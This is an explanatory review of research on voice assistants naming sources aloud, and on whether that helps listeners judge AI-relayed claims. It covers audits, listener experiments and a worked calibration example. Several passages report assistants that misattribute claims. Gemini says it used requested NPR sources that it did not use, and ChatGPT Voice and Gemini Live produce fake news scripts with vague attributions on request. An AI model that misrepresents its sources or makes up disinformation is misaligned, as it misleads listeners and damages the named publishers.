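# Does Spoken Source Attribution Help Users Judge AI-Relayed Claims?

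## What does a listener lose when an AI answer is spoken rather than shown?

Voice assistants and spoken chatbots take a question by voice and answer it aloud. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, describe how Amazon's Alexa transcribes the question, gets a text answer from a remote service, and converts the text to speech. In a 2019 survey of more than 800 smart-speaker owners by the American broadcaster NPR, 74% relied on voice assistants for general questions and 42% often sought news.

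Many of these answers contain a *relayed claim*, a statement that an AI system passes on from another source. On a screen, a reader can judge a relayed claim partly by nearby cues such as a logo, a date or a link. A spoken answer has only words and a voice, so it has to name the source aloud, as in "according to Reuters". It is unclear whether naming the source this way helps listeners believe true claims more than false ones, and whether they later remember where a claim came from. Few experiments have tested either question on people listening to an AI, and much of the evidence comes from related research on memory, persuasion and on-screen citations.

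Suppose someone asks how long a new passport takes. (The figures here are invented.) A laptop's results page shows six weeks on the passport office's own site, updated this week; ten weeks in a newspaper article from last spring; and three weeks in one person's post on a travel forum. A smart speaker says only "A new passport takes about ten weeks," without giving the source, its date or the other figures.

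That sentence may be a faithful copy of the newspaper article, but the listener cannot tell that it came from a newspaper or that the article is old, and here the date matters most. The answer also leaves out the other two figures, so the listener cannot tell that the sources disagree, and there is no link to open. A reader who missed the number can glance back at it, whereas the listener has to ask again and will probably get the same sentence. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos point out that web searchers are guided by rankings, brands, timestamps and similar cues. Alexa offered only a single result, with none of these cues.

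Speech accounts for only part of this loss, because answers on screens have also come to show fewer sources. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) traces how search engines moved from compiling sources, to recommending one, to extracting an answer from it. Typed chatbots often leave users even less to inspect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined records of conversations in which people read answers from ChatGPT and other chatbots and typed replies. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those answers, 31.9% used wording that invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% included a written-out web address. The saved records may have dropped some links that users saw, but the gap is wide. A page of search results is therefore not always the fair comparison for a spoken answer. Compared with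 a typed answer that has no links, a spoken one mainly takes away the chance to reread.

Users seem to want the sources that a spoken answer leaves out. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to indicate how factual a chatbot's answer is, participants judged credibility by the type of source (mainstream news organisations, government websites, academic papers) and its reputation. One asked for "three different places, three different sources". Several also remembered chatbots giving them links that were fabricated or would not open. These findings are stated preferences about sources shown beside an AI answer. They don't show whether sources help people judge claims, and people who ask for sources may not open them.

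### Why speech is harder to check

A spoken answer passes at the speaker's pace. In a proposal for studying bias in spoken search, Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) write that sound first enters working memory, the small store for information in use, and that effort spent following the words leaves less for reasoning about them. They add that sighted people are generally worse at understanding by ear than people with visual impairments.

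Readers look back to check earlier words without much thought. In *Processing Information During Regressions*, Sturt and Kwon (2018) report that about 10–15% of eye movements during reading go backwards. They also describe an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which each written word turned into a row of x's as soon as the reader's eye moved on, and comprehension fell. The experiment didn't involve AI or speech, but anyone listening to a spoken answer is in roughly the same position, because they can't look back at earlier words.

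Clinton-Lisell (2021) pooled 46 studies, with 4,687 participants, that compared reading with listening, and found no reliable overall difference in comprehension (g = 0.07, where g is the gap in standard deviations). Reading had a small advantage when readers set their own pace (0.13) and no reliable one when the experimenter set it. Its advantage was larger on questions that required inference (0.36), and there was no gap on questions about literal content. A listener should therefore take in "ten weeks" about as well as a reader does. Judging how far to trust that figure, given its source, looks more like inference, though the pooled results concern comprehension, not trust, accuracy of judgement or memory for sources.

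Vtyurina, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Text and Audio Search Interfaces*, came closer to the passport case. They presented Google results either as text or as clips in which a synthetic voice read out the title, web domain and summary. Listeners could only start and stop the clips. For each search task, 69 people online and 36 in a laboratory picked the most useful, second most useful and least useful of five results. With audio, about 0.17 fewer picks per task matched Google's own ranking, which is only a rough stand-in for quality. The two formats did not differ reliably on the single best result. The laboratory group also rated listening as more mentally demanding, with a median of 55 on a 100-point scale, against 32.5 for text. The study did not measure whether people believed what they heard or read.

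In that study's interviews, 32 of the 36 laboratory participants mentioned paying attention to the source when choosing. Yet some could not hear where the source ended and the content began. One said the sources "kind of like blended into actual information". Another, asked whether the web address had affected the choice, replied, "Was there a URL there?" Layout and colour separate the publisher from the claim on a results page, but the voice in these clips was flat, so listeners had little except word order to tell the two apart.

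### Source monitoring

Even a listener who catches the source has to remember it. *Source monitoring* is the process by which people work out where a memory or belief came from, and research on it usually starts from the framework in *Source Monitoring*, by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993). Johnson and Mitchell explain, in an encyclopedia entry of the same title, that a memory typically carries no label stating its origin, so people infer the origin from whatever features of the experience they recall, such as sights, sounds, the place, or what they were thinking at the time. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures, and so attributes it to radio rather than television.

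Most of these judgements are quick. When a mistake would have serious consequences, people tend to slow down and look for other facts that support or rule out a possible source. Someone who vividly remembers Frank talking at a party may reject that memory on recalling that Frank was out of town that night. According to Johnson and Mitchell, the same process produces both correct and mistaken judgements, and mistakes are more common when people's attention was divided while they were learning the information or when the possible sources are similar.

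The kitchen speaker meets both conditions. The listener hears the passport figure, the football result and a health tip in the same voice from the same shelf, often while cooking. If the listener later remembers the sound and the place, those memories will point to the assistant. Only a few words at the start of a sentence distinguish the passport office from the travel forum. The framework therefore predicts poor *source memory*, meaning correct memory for who or what supplied a piece of information, rather than for the information itself. Experiments are needed to test this prediction.

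A listener may remember the information itself well enough but not where it came from. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, explain that people can recognise something as familiar from a vaguer memory than they need to name its source. People also guess the source from the content. *Source memory for advertisements* describes a reader who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

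### Attribution, hedge and citation

A designer can try to make up for the missing page by adding words to the answer. *Spoken attribution* names the source of a claim: "According to the passport office, a new passport takes six weeks." A *hedge* signals less than full certainty: "A new passport probably takes about six weeks." A *citation* points to a specific document the user could inspect, usually through a link on a screen: "A new passport takes six weeks [link to the passport office's page on waiting times]."

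Attribution gives a listener grounds for belief or doubt only if the listener knows something about the source. A hedge signals that a claim deserves less belief, whoever the source is. A citation makes checking possible, and Biswas and Lin claim no more than that, since the linked page may not support the claim. They class a phrase like "according to the agency's official notice" separately from a link because the phrase suggests that evidence exists without giving the user anything to inspect. Spoken attribution likewise gives the listener nothing to inspect unless the assistant also sends something to a screen.

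Naming a source and hedging in the same sentence can also make it unclear whose uncertainty the hedge expresses. If an assistant says, "According to the passport office, it's probably six weeks," a listener who trusts the office needs to know whether the office is unsure of its waiting times or the assistant is unsure that it has read the page correctly.

### Four outcomes that come apart

Studies often report that attribution "works" without separating its possible effects on trust, reliance and discernment. *Trust* is a willingness to regard a speaker or system as dependable. Biswas and Lin distinguish it from *reliance*, which is going along with an answer, even while privately doubting it. *Discernment* is the difference between how credible people find true claims and how credible they find false ones. If hearing a source's name makes someone believe true and false claims more by the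 same amount, it has increased their trust but not their discernment.

*Calibration* is the match between how strongly people believe claims and how often those claims are true. If a listener is 80% sure of each of a hundred claims and eighty are true, the listener is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which twenty are false. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes a language model's ability to estimate its average error rate from its ability to identify which of its answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) makes a similar distinction for people's confidence in AI answers, measuring calibration separately from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

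Remembering a claim and its source later is also separate from judging the claim when it is heard. A listener may judge it well on the day but a month later recall only the figure "ten weeks". A memory error also doesn't establish what a person believes. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* raises the possibility that a juror remembers a detail, or attributes it to the wrong source, without letting it affect the verdict.

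### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how far trust can differ from good judgement. Suppose half the claims an assistant relays come from an official site that is right 95% of the time, and half from a forum that is right 50% of the time. Overall, 72.5% of the claims are true. Three listeners each estimate the probability that each claim is true.

The Brier score grades such probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts, and in its usual modern form it is the mean squared error of a stated probability:

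Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.250.

Ana ignores the sources and believes every claim at 72.5%. Her score is 0.725 × 0.275² + 0.275 × 0.725², or about 0.199. Ben hears the attributions and knows how reliable each source is, so he believes claims from the official site at 95% and claims from the forum at 50%. He scores 0.0475 on the half of the claims that come from the official site and 0.25 on the half that come from the forum, for an average of about 0.149. Carla also hears the attributions, but she thinks any named source is a good one, so she believes every claim at 95%. Her score is 0.725 × 0.05² + 0.275 × 0.95², or 0.250.

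| Listener | Belief in official site | Belief in forum | Average belief | Discernment (percentage points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, ignores sources | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 | 0.199 |
| Ben, uses them correctly | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 25 | 0.149 |
| Carla, believes any named source | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.250 |

Carla would have done better if the assistant had named no sources and she had judged claims as Ana does. With the attributions, she does no better than someone who answers 50% to every claim. Yet researchers who measured only average trust would count her as the success. They would find no effect in Ben, because his average belief equals Ana's, although he is the only one of the three who can tell true claims from false ones better than chance.

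Ben needs to catch the source's name and know roughly how reliable that source is, but he does not need exact figures. If he only leaned the right way, to 80% for the official site and 65% for the forum, he would still score about 0.171. For a listener whose belief is already right on average, attribution helps only if it moves belief in different directions for different sources, up for the official site and down for the forum. A uniform rise can help someone who started out too sceptical. Moving from 50% to 72.5% on every claim improves that person's score from 0.250 to 0.199, but their discernment stays at zero.

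## How often do voice assistants name a source, and is the name right?

Ben's advantage in that calculation depends on whether the assistant names a source and whether it names the right one. Researchers, fact checkers and broadcasters have tested both in real products by asking questions and checking the answers. No ordinary listeners took part in these audits, so the results show what assistants say, not what people trust, judge correctly or remember.

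### Alexa's sources in 2019

Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos ran their audit over two weeks in the autumn of 2019, so they tested a much older version of Alexa than today's. Each day they took the 20 topics trending on Google in the United States and asked an Echo Plus speaker about each one in four ways, such as "What is new with...?" and "Can you tell me about...?" A synthetic voice asked the questions, and software transcribed the replies. Alexa replied to 1,024 of the 1,112 queries and had understood the topic in 777 of those it answered.

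Alexa gave no source for its information in 60.4% of the 777 replies. Wikipedia supplied 18.6%. News organisations supplied only 1.4%, or about eleven replies, all from Reuters or *The Washington Post*, although every question concerned a topic in the news. In another 14.6%, Alexa said it had found nothing. Excluding those, about 71% of replies had no source.

A missing source rarely meant a wrong answer. Of the 556 replies that were relevant to the question, 99.4% were accurate and three were wrong. With so few errors, even perfect attribution could hardly have helped anyone tell true replies from false ones. The standard was lenient, though, because a reply counted as accurate if it had been true at any time up to then. The ten-week passport figure would pass if it was right last spring. Alexa more often failed by misunderstanding the question. When asked what had happened at Popeyes, a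 fast-food chain in the news over a killing at one of its restaurants, it gave information about Popeye, the cartoon character.

A source's name can reveal little about the quality of an answer, as two of Alexa's replies about the impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump show. Alexa credited Wikipedia and went back to George Washington's administration when asked what was going on with the impeachment. When asked what was new with it, Alexa reported that two State Department officials would testify on Wednesday. The second reply, as Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos quote it, names no source, but it is the one that a person following the news would have wanted. A listener could at least have guessed from the word "Wikipedia" that the first reply would give background.

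### Fact checkers credited with the claims they refute

Five years later, Alexa was attributing claims to sources that had rejected them. In October 2024, a reader told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that they had asked Alexa whether the recent Northern Lights displays were natural. Alexa's reply began "From fullfact.org" and said that HAARP, a research facility in Alaska, had generated the displays. Full Fact had published an article refuting that claim.

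Full Fact's staff then asked Alexa other questions and found more misattributed claims. Alexa credited Full Fact with saying that members of Parliament can claim £50 for a breakfast, that Keir Starmer had announced a diplomatic boycott of Israel, and that the boxer Mike Tyson had encouraged a boycott on television. Full Fact had checked all three claims and found them false or without evidence. Alexa answered some other questions correctly. For example, when asked whether Nurofen tablets contain graphene oxide, it relayed Full Fact's finding that they don't.

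Full Fact could only infer what had gone wrong. Almost all its articles open with a box summarising the claim, followed by a box giving the verdict. It labels both with ClaimReview, a web standard meant to help search engines and social media companies tell the claim from the verdict. Alexa had apparently used the text of the claim box as its answer and left out the verdict. Listeners therefore heard the fact checker's name and then the claim, without the verdict that readers of the article would see next.

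Amazon said it was working on the problem, and the original questions soon stopped producing the errors. The following week, Full Fact tried different questions and found more errors, which it described in *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024). One question was whether the US Food and Drug Administration had denied that there was scientific evidence for mpox. Alexa began its answer with "From aap.com.au" and said the agency had stated there was no evidence the virus exists. The site belongs to the Australian Associated Press (AAP), whose fact check had found the opposite. Alexa credited the AAP with three more claims that the AAP had debunked, including one that Australia would owe the World Health Organization more than $5 billion a year. It also credited VERA Files, a Philippine fact checker, with a story about Ferdinand Marcos's gold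 at the Bank of England.

Amazon's fuller reply supported Full Fact's guess. A spokesperson said its systems had pulled the responses "out of context from their sources", including fact-checking sites that print false claims to debunk them. Amazon said Alexa had given the wrong answers "a very small number of times" and that the company had fixed them as soon as it heard of them. By the next day, Alexa no longer gave false answers to those questions. But new questions had exposed the same fault a week after the first complaint, which suggests Amazon had at first corrected individual answers without fixing the cause.

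Google Assistant had the same fault. It gave no false answers when Full Fact asked the problem questions in their ordinary form, but when a tester asked what fullfact.org said about the Northern Lights, it replied with the HAARP claim. A user who asks for a trusted source by name could therefore get a worse answer than one who simply asks the question.

In these cases the words did come from the named website, but the attribution was wrong because the publisher had quoted the claim without endorsing it. Another Alexa answer credited a site called 3u.com with the news that Apple had removed the messaging app Telegram from its store. Full Fact suspects that this came from a 2018 article that was correct when it appeared. Here the source had endorsed the claim, but the claim was out of date, and the spoken answer gave no date.

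Errors like the Northern Lights one do the most harm to listeners who use sources sensibly. If the assistant credits the official site with a claim the site has refuted, Ben, at 95% belief, gets a Brier score of 0.90 on that claim, and Ana, at 72.5%, gets 0.53. If more than about 12% of the answers credited to the site have this error, and the rest are still right 95% of the time, Ben scores worse than Ana across all answers credited to the site. Ben could lower his trust in the label only if he knew how often it was wrong.

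Full Fact's tests can't show that rate. Its staff chose questions on topics that fact checkers had covered, and the voice assistants answered many of the questions correctly or not at all.

The error may also harm the named publisher. The head of VERA Files' online verification team said the mistake "makes us sound like purveyors of disinformation". In BBC survey research, 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the finding isn't specific to speech.

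### How often typed answers get the source wrong

The best evidence on how often assistants name sources correctly comes from text. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covered typed questions and written answers. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

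The 31% figure for sourcing problems includes links that didn't support the claim, missing sources, and unverifiable attributions, so it doesn't measure how often assistants name the wrong source. The figure closest to spoken attribution is for answers that used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to a different publisher or gave no direct link. Graders found this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

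The study's prompts may have encouraged the habit. Every question opened with a request to use the broadcaster's material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to use the requested sources without doing so. In one case Gemini attributed most of its answer to NPR, the American broadcaster, but none of the eleven sources it listed were NPR's. A reader could have spotted the mismatch by checking the list, but a listener would have heard only NPR's name if Gemini had spoken the same answer.

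Some attributions misrepresented a source the assistant had consulted. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. On the same question, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as news reporting.

Current products probably have lower rates than these. In the BBC's portion of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between the first round and this one, and AI companies have since replaced their models. The EBU still relied on the study in July 2026, when it called for rules on AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

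### Three voice assistants in 2026

A more recent audit, *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), did use speech. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Alexa+, the version of Alexa that Amazon built on a large language model. It tested each assistant on 20 false claims, five each on health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. For each claim, NewsGuard asked whether it was true (an innocent prompt), asked how or why it had happened as if it were true (a leading prompt), and asked for a script presenting it as fact (a malign prompt).

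| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 5% (1 of 20) | 5% (1 of 20) | 0% |
| Leading | 10% (2 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) | 0% |
| Malign | 50% (10 of 20) | 45% (9 of 20) | 0% |
| All prompts | 22% (13 of 60) | 23% (14 of 60) | 0% |

*Share of answers that repeated the false claim*

The opening paragraph of NewsGuard's article swaps the two malign figures. Only with the figures in the table's order do the results add up to NewsGuard's totals of 13 and 14. That order also matches how The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* describes NewsGuard's chart.

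The first row matters most to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. One slip in 20 is low, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate as high as about 25%. The malign row mainly measures whether an assistant will write fake news on request. The danger there is to people who later hear the clip without knowing how it was made.

The audit's graders recorded whether an assistant debunked the claim, avoided the question or repeated the falsehood, but not whether it named a source. Some of the fake broadcasts did include vague attributions. ChatGPT's radio segment about France preparing for war credited a leaked document to "Algerian media". Gemini's false story about an American immigration agent cited "ongoing investigations" and hedged with "reportedly". Neither attribution identified anything a listener could check, and both made the clips sound more like news.

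Leila Rouhi, a vice-president at Amazon, told NewsGuard that Alexa+'s clean record is partly due to its news partners, which include the Associated Press, Reuters, *The New York Times* and more than 200 local newspapers. Rouhi also credited safeguards built into the product. NewsGuard takes the result as a sign that access to accurate news can stop a bot from spreading falsehoods, but its audit couldn't separate the effect of the partnerships from that of the safeguards.

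Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* tested written answers and found that licensing deals with publishers did not guarantee that those publishers would be cited accurately. Typed chatbots have since had better results on falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives and concluded that the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

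### Where the source goes in current products

OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT Voice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), one model now handles the conversation and passes any question that needs a web search to a second model, then speaks the result. Users can therefore hear a source's name only if the second model passes it back to the first. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI GPT-Live Brings Search Into ChatGPT Voice* noted that the announcement left open whether a spoken answer would name its sources, show them on screen or omit them.

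OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, doesn't settle that either. It says that the words of each reply appear in the chat as the assistant speaks and that users can review the conversation afterwards, so people looking at a screen can reread what they heard. But the page also describes conversations that continue while the phone is locked or take place through a car's dashboard. OpenAI is due to retire its older voice modes on 11 December 2026 and move their users to the new one.

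Google's documented tools for showing sources are also visual. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes a Sources button that appears below a response only when Gemini has provided links. The page covers the Gemini apps in general, not spoken conversation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Search Live (Voice) With Citation Cards* reports that Google has tested citation cards in Search Live, the spoken version of its AI search.

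Amazon has come closest to an audio-only product. The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Alexa feature generates entire podcast episodes using AI* describes episodes in which two synthetic co-hosts discuss a subject the user chooses, drawing on licensed journalism from more than 200 newsrooms. A listener can learn from a list of partners which newsrooms Amazon works with, but not which one is the source of a particular sentence.

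An audit of typed answers gives some idea of how often a voice assistant would leave out the source if it read only the wording aloud. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian news articles with web search on. Of the answers, 52% linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in their wording, ranging from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. Read aloud without their links, the other 72% would have credited no Canadian source. With web search off, 92% of the answers that showed some knowledge of a story gave no source of any kind. Explicitly asking for sources raised the naming rate to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude.

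## Does naming a source aloud change what listeners believe?

Naming the right source aloud helps only if listeners take it into account. *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2023) tested whether they do in two online experiments, with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. Some participants heard answers in Alexa's synthetic voice, and others read the same words on a screen. The main measure was how credible participants found each answer immediately afterwards.

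### How listeners reacted to a source's name

Gaiser and Utz told participants that the answers came from a new smart speaker or search engine called Yoursearch. Each participant received six answers, and those who read them saw one at a time, formatted like a search result. Two answers were about health, two gave simple facts such as the number of bones in the body, and two gave advice. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information. For example, one answer gave good advice on stopping a nosebleed, while another recommended feeding a wolf.

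Gaiser and Utz randomly varied whether an answer credited a credible source, a less credible source or none. The credible sources were official authorities and public broadcasters, and the less credible ones were commercial websites, lifestyle magazines and question-and-answer sites. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

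| Source named | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 5.80 | 5.65 |
| Less credible | 5.40 | 5.30 |
| None | 5.79 | 5.37 |

*Average credibility ratings in the first experiment*

Listeners rated an answer 0.40 points lower when it credited a less credible source than when it credited a credible one, and readers rated it 0.35 points lower. The two groups differed when an answer named no source. Compared with answers that credited a credible source, readers rated these 0.28 points lower, almost as large a drop as for a less credible source, while listeners rated them only 0.01 points lower. Listeners therefore believed an unattributed claim about as readily as one from a public authority.

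In speech, naming a weak source made listeners believe a claim less, but naming a good source didn't make them believe it more. Listeners should therefore believe the passport answer about as much when it credits the passport office as when it credits nobody, and less when it credits a travel forum. A company that wants its assistant to sound believable has little reason to name weak sources, even though naming them would make listeners more careful.

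The effect on belief was small compared with the difference in how participants rated the sources. At the end of the first experiment, they rated the credible sources 5.23 out of 7 on average and the less credible ones 3.20, a gap of about two points. Their belief in the claims differed by only about 0.4.

Source names also mattered less to people who cared about the topic. In the first experiment, participants who found a topic relevant to their lives rated answers about it highly whatever the source. Gaiser and Utz had expected this, because psychologists have long found that people rely more on shortcuts such as a source's reputation when a subject matters little to them. Someone who urgently needs a passport might therefore pay less attention to the source than someone who is curious.

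People who use voice assistants say they want to know the sources. Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken (2025), in *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues*, surveyed 803 regular users in Germany about answers on climate change, COVID-19 or politics. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the importance of being told the sources at 5.3 on average. Gaiser and Utz studied different people and a different kind of question, but their listeners didn't penalise an answer for leaving its source out. Gaiser and Utz suggest that people have learned to use source names when they hear them but hardly notice when they are missing. Source names are often missing; Alexa gave no source in 60.4% of the replies that Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos audited.

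### True claims and false claims

Both groups gave accurate answers higher ratings than false ones, but the gap was smaller in speech. The last column of this table gives discernment in rating points.

| Experiment | Channel | Accurate answers | False answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| First | Read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| Second | Heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |
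| Second | Read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |

Gaiser and Utz seem to have made an error in the first experiment's figures for accurate answers. They report 5.79 for both listeners and readers, which doesn't fit their overall averages of 5.66 for speech and 5.44 for text. Their regression table implies about 5.85 for listeners and 5.73 for readers, which makes discernment 0.36 in speech and 0.57 in text. With either set of figures, listeners were worse than readers at telling true from false.

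Both listeners and readers were poor at telling true answers from false ones. False answers still averaged more than 5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, even though some of them gave advice as bad as feeding a wolf. A dubious source lowered an answer's credibility at least as much as false content did for listeners in the first experiment, whereas false content mattered considerably more than the source for readers.

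### What the second experiment confirmed

Gaiser and Utz ran the second experiment with new participants and the same materials, and preregistered their predictions. Two predictions held. Listeners again rated the answers as more credible than readers did (5.75 against 5.54), and the gap between true and false claims was again smaller in speech.

Gaiser and Utz's prediction about missing sources was not supported. They expected the effect of the source to differ between speech and text, as it had before, but the overall test was not significant (p = .17, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six). They also did not replicate the first experiment's finding that missing sources produced a larger difference between speech and text when people cared little about the topic (p = .69).

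The overall test failed, but the paper's regression table shows a significant coefficient for the combination of speech and no source (0.28 points, p = .006). These results are hard to reconcile. The overall test covers two comparisons, one for the missing source and one for the less credible source. If both results came from the same model, the overall statistic could not be smaller than the statistic for either comparison. But the coefficient implies a statistic of about 7.5, and the overall statistic is only 3.52. The table also lists 399 participants, the number in the first experiment. Gaiser and Utz may have run the two analyses on different data, or one of the figures may be wrong.

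The paper's text and table conflict mainly on readers' ratings. The averages in the text are 5.58 for answers with no source and 5.60 for answers with a credible source, so leaving out the source did not lower ratings on screen either. The table's figures would mean that readers marked down answers with no source by 0.19 points. There is no such conflict for listeners, who rated answers with no source at 5.91 and answers with a credible source at 5.81. Both experiments therefore support the finding that leaving out the source does not lower ratings in speech, but whether speech differs from text in this respect is unsettled.

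Gaiser has since completed a doctoral thesis on the subject at IWM, a German research institute. According to the institute's news item *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), the thesis concludes that people find the same information more credible when they hear it than when they read it, even when no source is given. It also concludes that users rarely question what smart speakers tell them.

### Reacting to a source is not the same as using it well

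These experiments show that listeners are sensitive to sources, but they can't show that naming sources made listeners' beliefs more accurate, because Gaiser and Utz varied source and accuracy independently. The advice about the wolf was as likely to be attributed to a public authority as to a lifestyle magazine, so the names gave no information about which answers were true. A participant who marked down every answer from a weak source would, on average, have marked down as many true answers as false ones.

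This design is the right way to separate the effect of a name from the effect of content. But to measure whether attribution improves calibration, researchers would need to use sources that differ in how often they are right and ask for beliefs in a form they can compare with the truth. A credibility rating of 5.8 out of 7 isn't a probability, so researchers can't tell whether it is too high.

Outside the laboratory, official sites are presumably right more often than question-and-answer sites, so reacting to names as listeners did in the first experiment would help. To estimate roughly how much, suppose that Ana, the imaginary listener who believed every claim at 72.5%, now reacts this way. The official site's name leaves her belief unchanged, while the forum's name lowers it by 0.39 of a rating point. If the rating scale ran evenly from 0% to 100%, her belief in the forum's claims would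 drop by 6.5 percentage points, to 66%. Her Brier score would improve from 0.199 to about 0.187, a quarter of the way to Ben's 0.149.

Gaiser and Utz's paper doesn't show whether people tell true answers from false ones better when the source is named, because they analysed source and accuracy in separate models. Their data are public, so other researchers could check. The first experiment also included a question about recall, but they left it out of the paper as less relevant to their theme, so the paper doesn't show whether listeners who rated an answer lower could still name its source afterwards.

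People may react less strongly to sources in everyday listening. Participants heard recordings and had nothing else to do, whereas people often cook or drive while an assistant talks. Gaiser and Utz expect people to evaluate answers even less critically in those conditions.

### The same answer from Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa

Unlike a search page, a smart speaker speaks aloud and answers questions as a person would in conversation. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein, Utz and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two features by adding a typed chatbot.

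Anderl and colleagues gave British participants the same information in one of three forms. One group read what looked like a Wikipedia page, another watched ChatGPT type out the answer, and a third watched a video of Alexa speaking it. Half the answers were accurate. The rest contained two to four errors, some of which contradicted other parts of the same answer. One advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it would not notice them. The researchers excluded people who had looked up the answers online, which left 556 participants in the first experiment and 666 in the second. They measured credibility but did not vary whether an answer named its source.

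In both experiments, people found the information more credible from Alexa than from the encyclopedia page, and they were worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones with Alexa. ChatGPT fell in between. In the first experiment, discernment was better with ChatGPT than with Alexa and not reliably different from the encyclopedia. In the second, it was worse with ChatGPT than with the encyclopedia and not reliably different from Alexa. It is therefore well supported that a talking assistant is at a disadvantage to a static page, but the results differ on how much of this comes from sound and how much from conversation.

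The second experiment also included unbranded versions of all three forms. Removing the names Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa made no detectable difference to credibility or discernment. The way the answer was presented mattered more than the product's name.

Participants in a study by Anderl and colleagues said that, in general, they trusted information from online encyclopedias more than information from the other kinds of product. Yet people rated specific answers as less credible when they read them in an encyclopedia. A survey of general trust would therefore have been misleading about which answers people found more credible.

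A recent experiment suggests that a conversational format can make false claims more believable, even in writing. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), 405 people in Poland read two true and two false health claims. The false ones promoted urine therapy and said that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants read all four claims as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum discussion. They found the false claims more credible in both conversational formats than in the article. The forum discussion involved no AI, so the label "ChatGPT" can't explain the whole effect. But forum posts may have persuaded people for a different reason, such as the sense that other users had had the same experience.

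### Whom do listeners take to be the source?

When an assistant says "according to the passport office", listeners can judge either the assistant (the near source) or the office (the distant source). If they think of the assistant as the one telling them the fact, naming the office may have little influence on what they believe.

In late 2018, researchers studied this question in two online surveys of 1,288 students and employees at a large German university. Each participant clicked through seven recorded exchanges with either Alexa or Google Assistant. Three of the answers were news about Europe's new data protection law. They came from established German media, which the assistant didn't name. The researchers then asked participants where the information had come from.

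| Answer | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | 8.8% | 32.6% |
| Another source | 79.4% | 51.4% |
| Don't know | 11.8% | 16.0% |

So most people understood that the assistant was relaying information, even when it named no source. People credited Google Assistant nearly four times as often as Alexa, perhaps because they already think of Google as a place to look things up. The result also depends on people being asked, since someone who can work out that Alexa must have got its news from somewhere may not think about it while listening.

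The surveys also asked how competent, honest and well-meaning the assistant seemed. People who named the assistant as the source trusted it no more or less than people who thought it was relaying someone else's information. How credible people found the news and what they thought of Amazon or Google were among the best predictors of how competent and honest the assistant seemed. These are correlations from a single sitting, so trust in the assistant may have raised people's opinion of the news rather than the reverse. Still, they suggest that when an answer names no outlet, listeners may partly rely on the reputation of the company behind the assistant.

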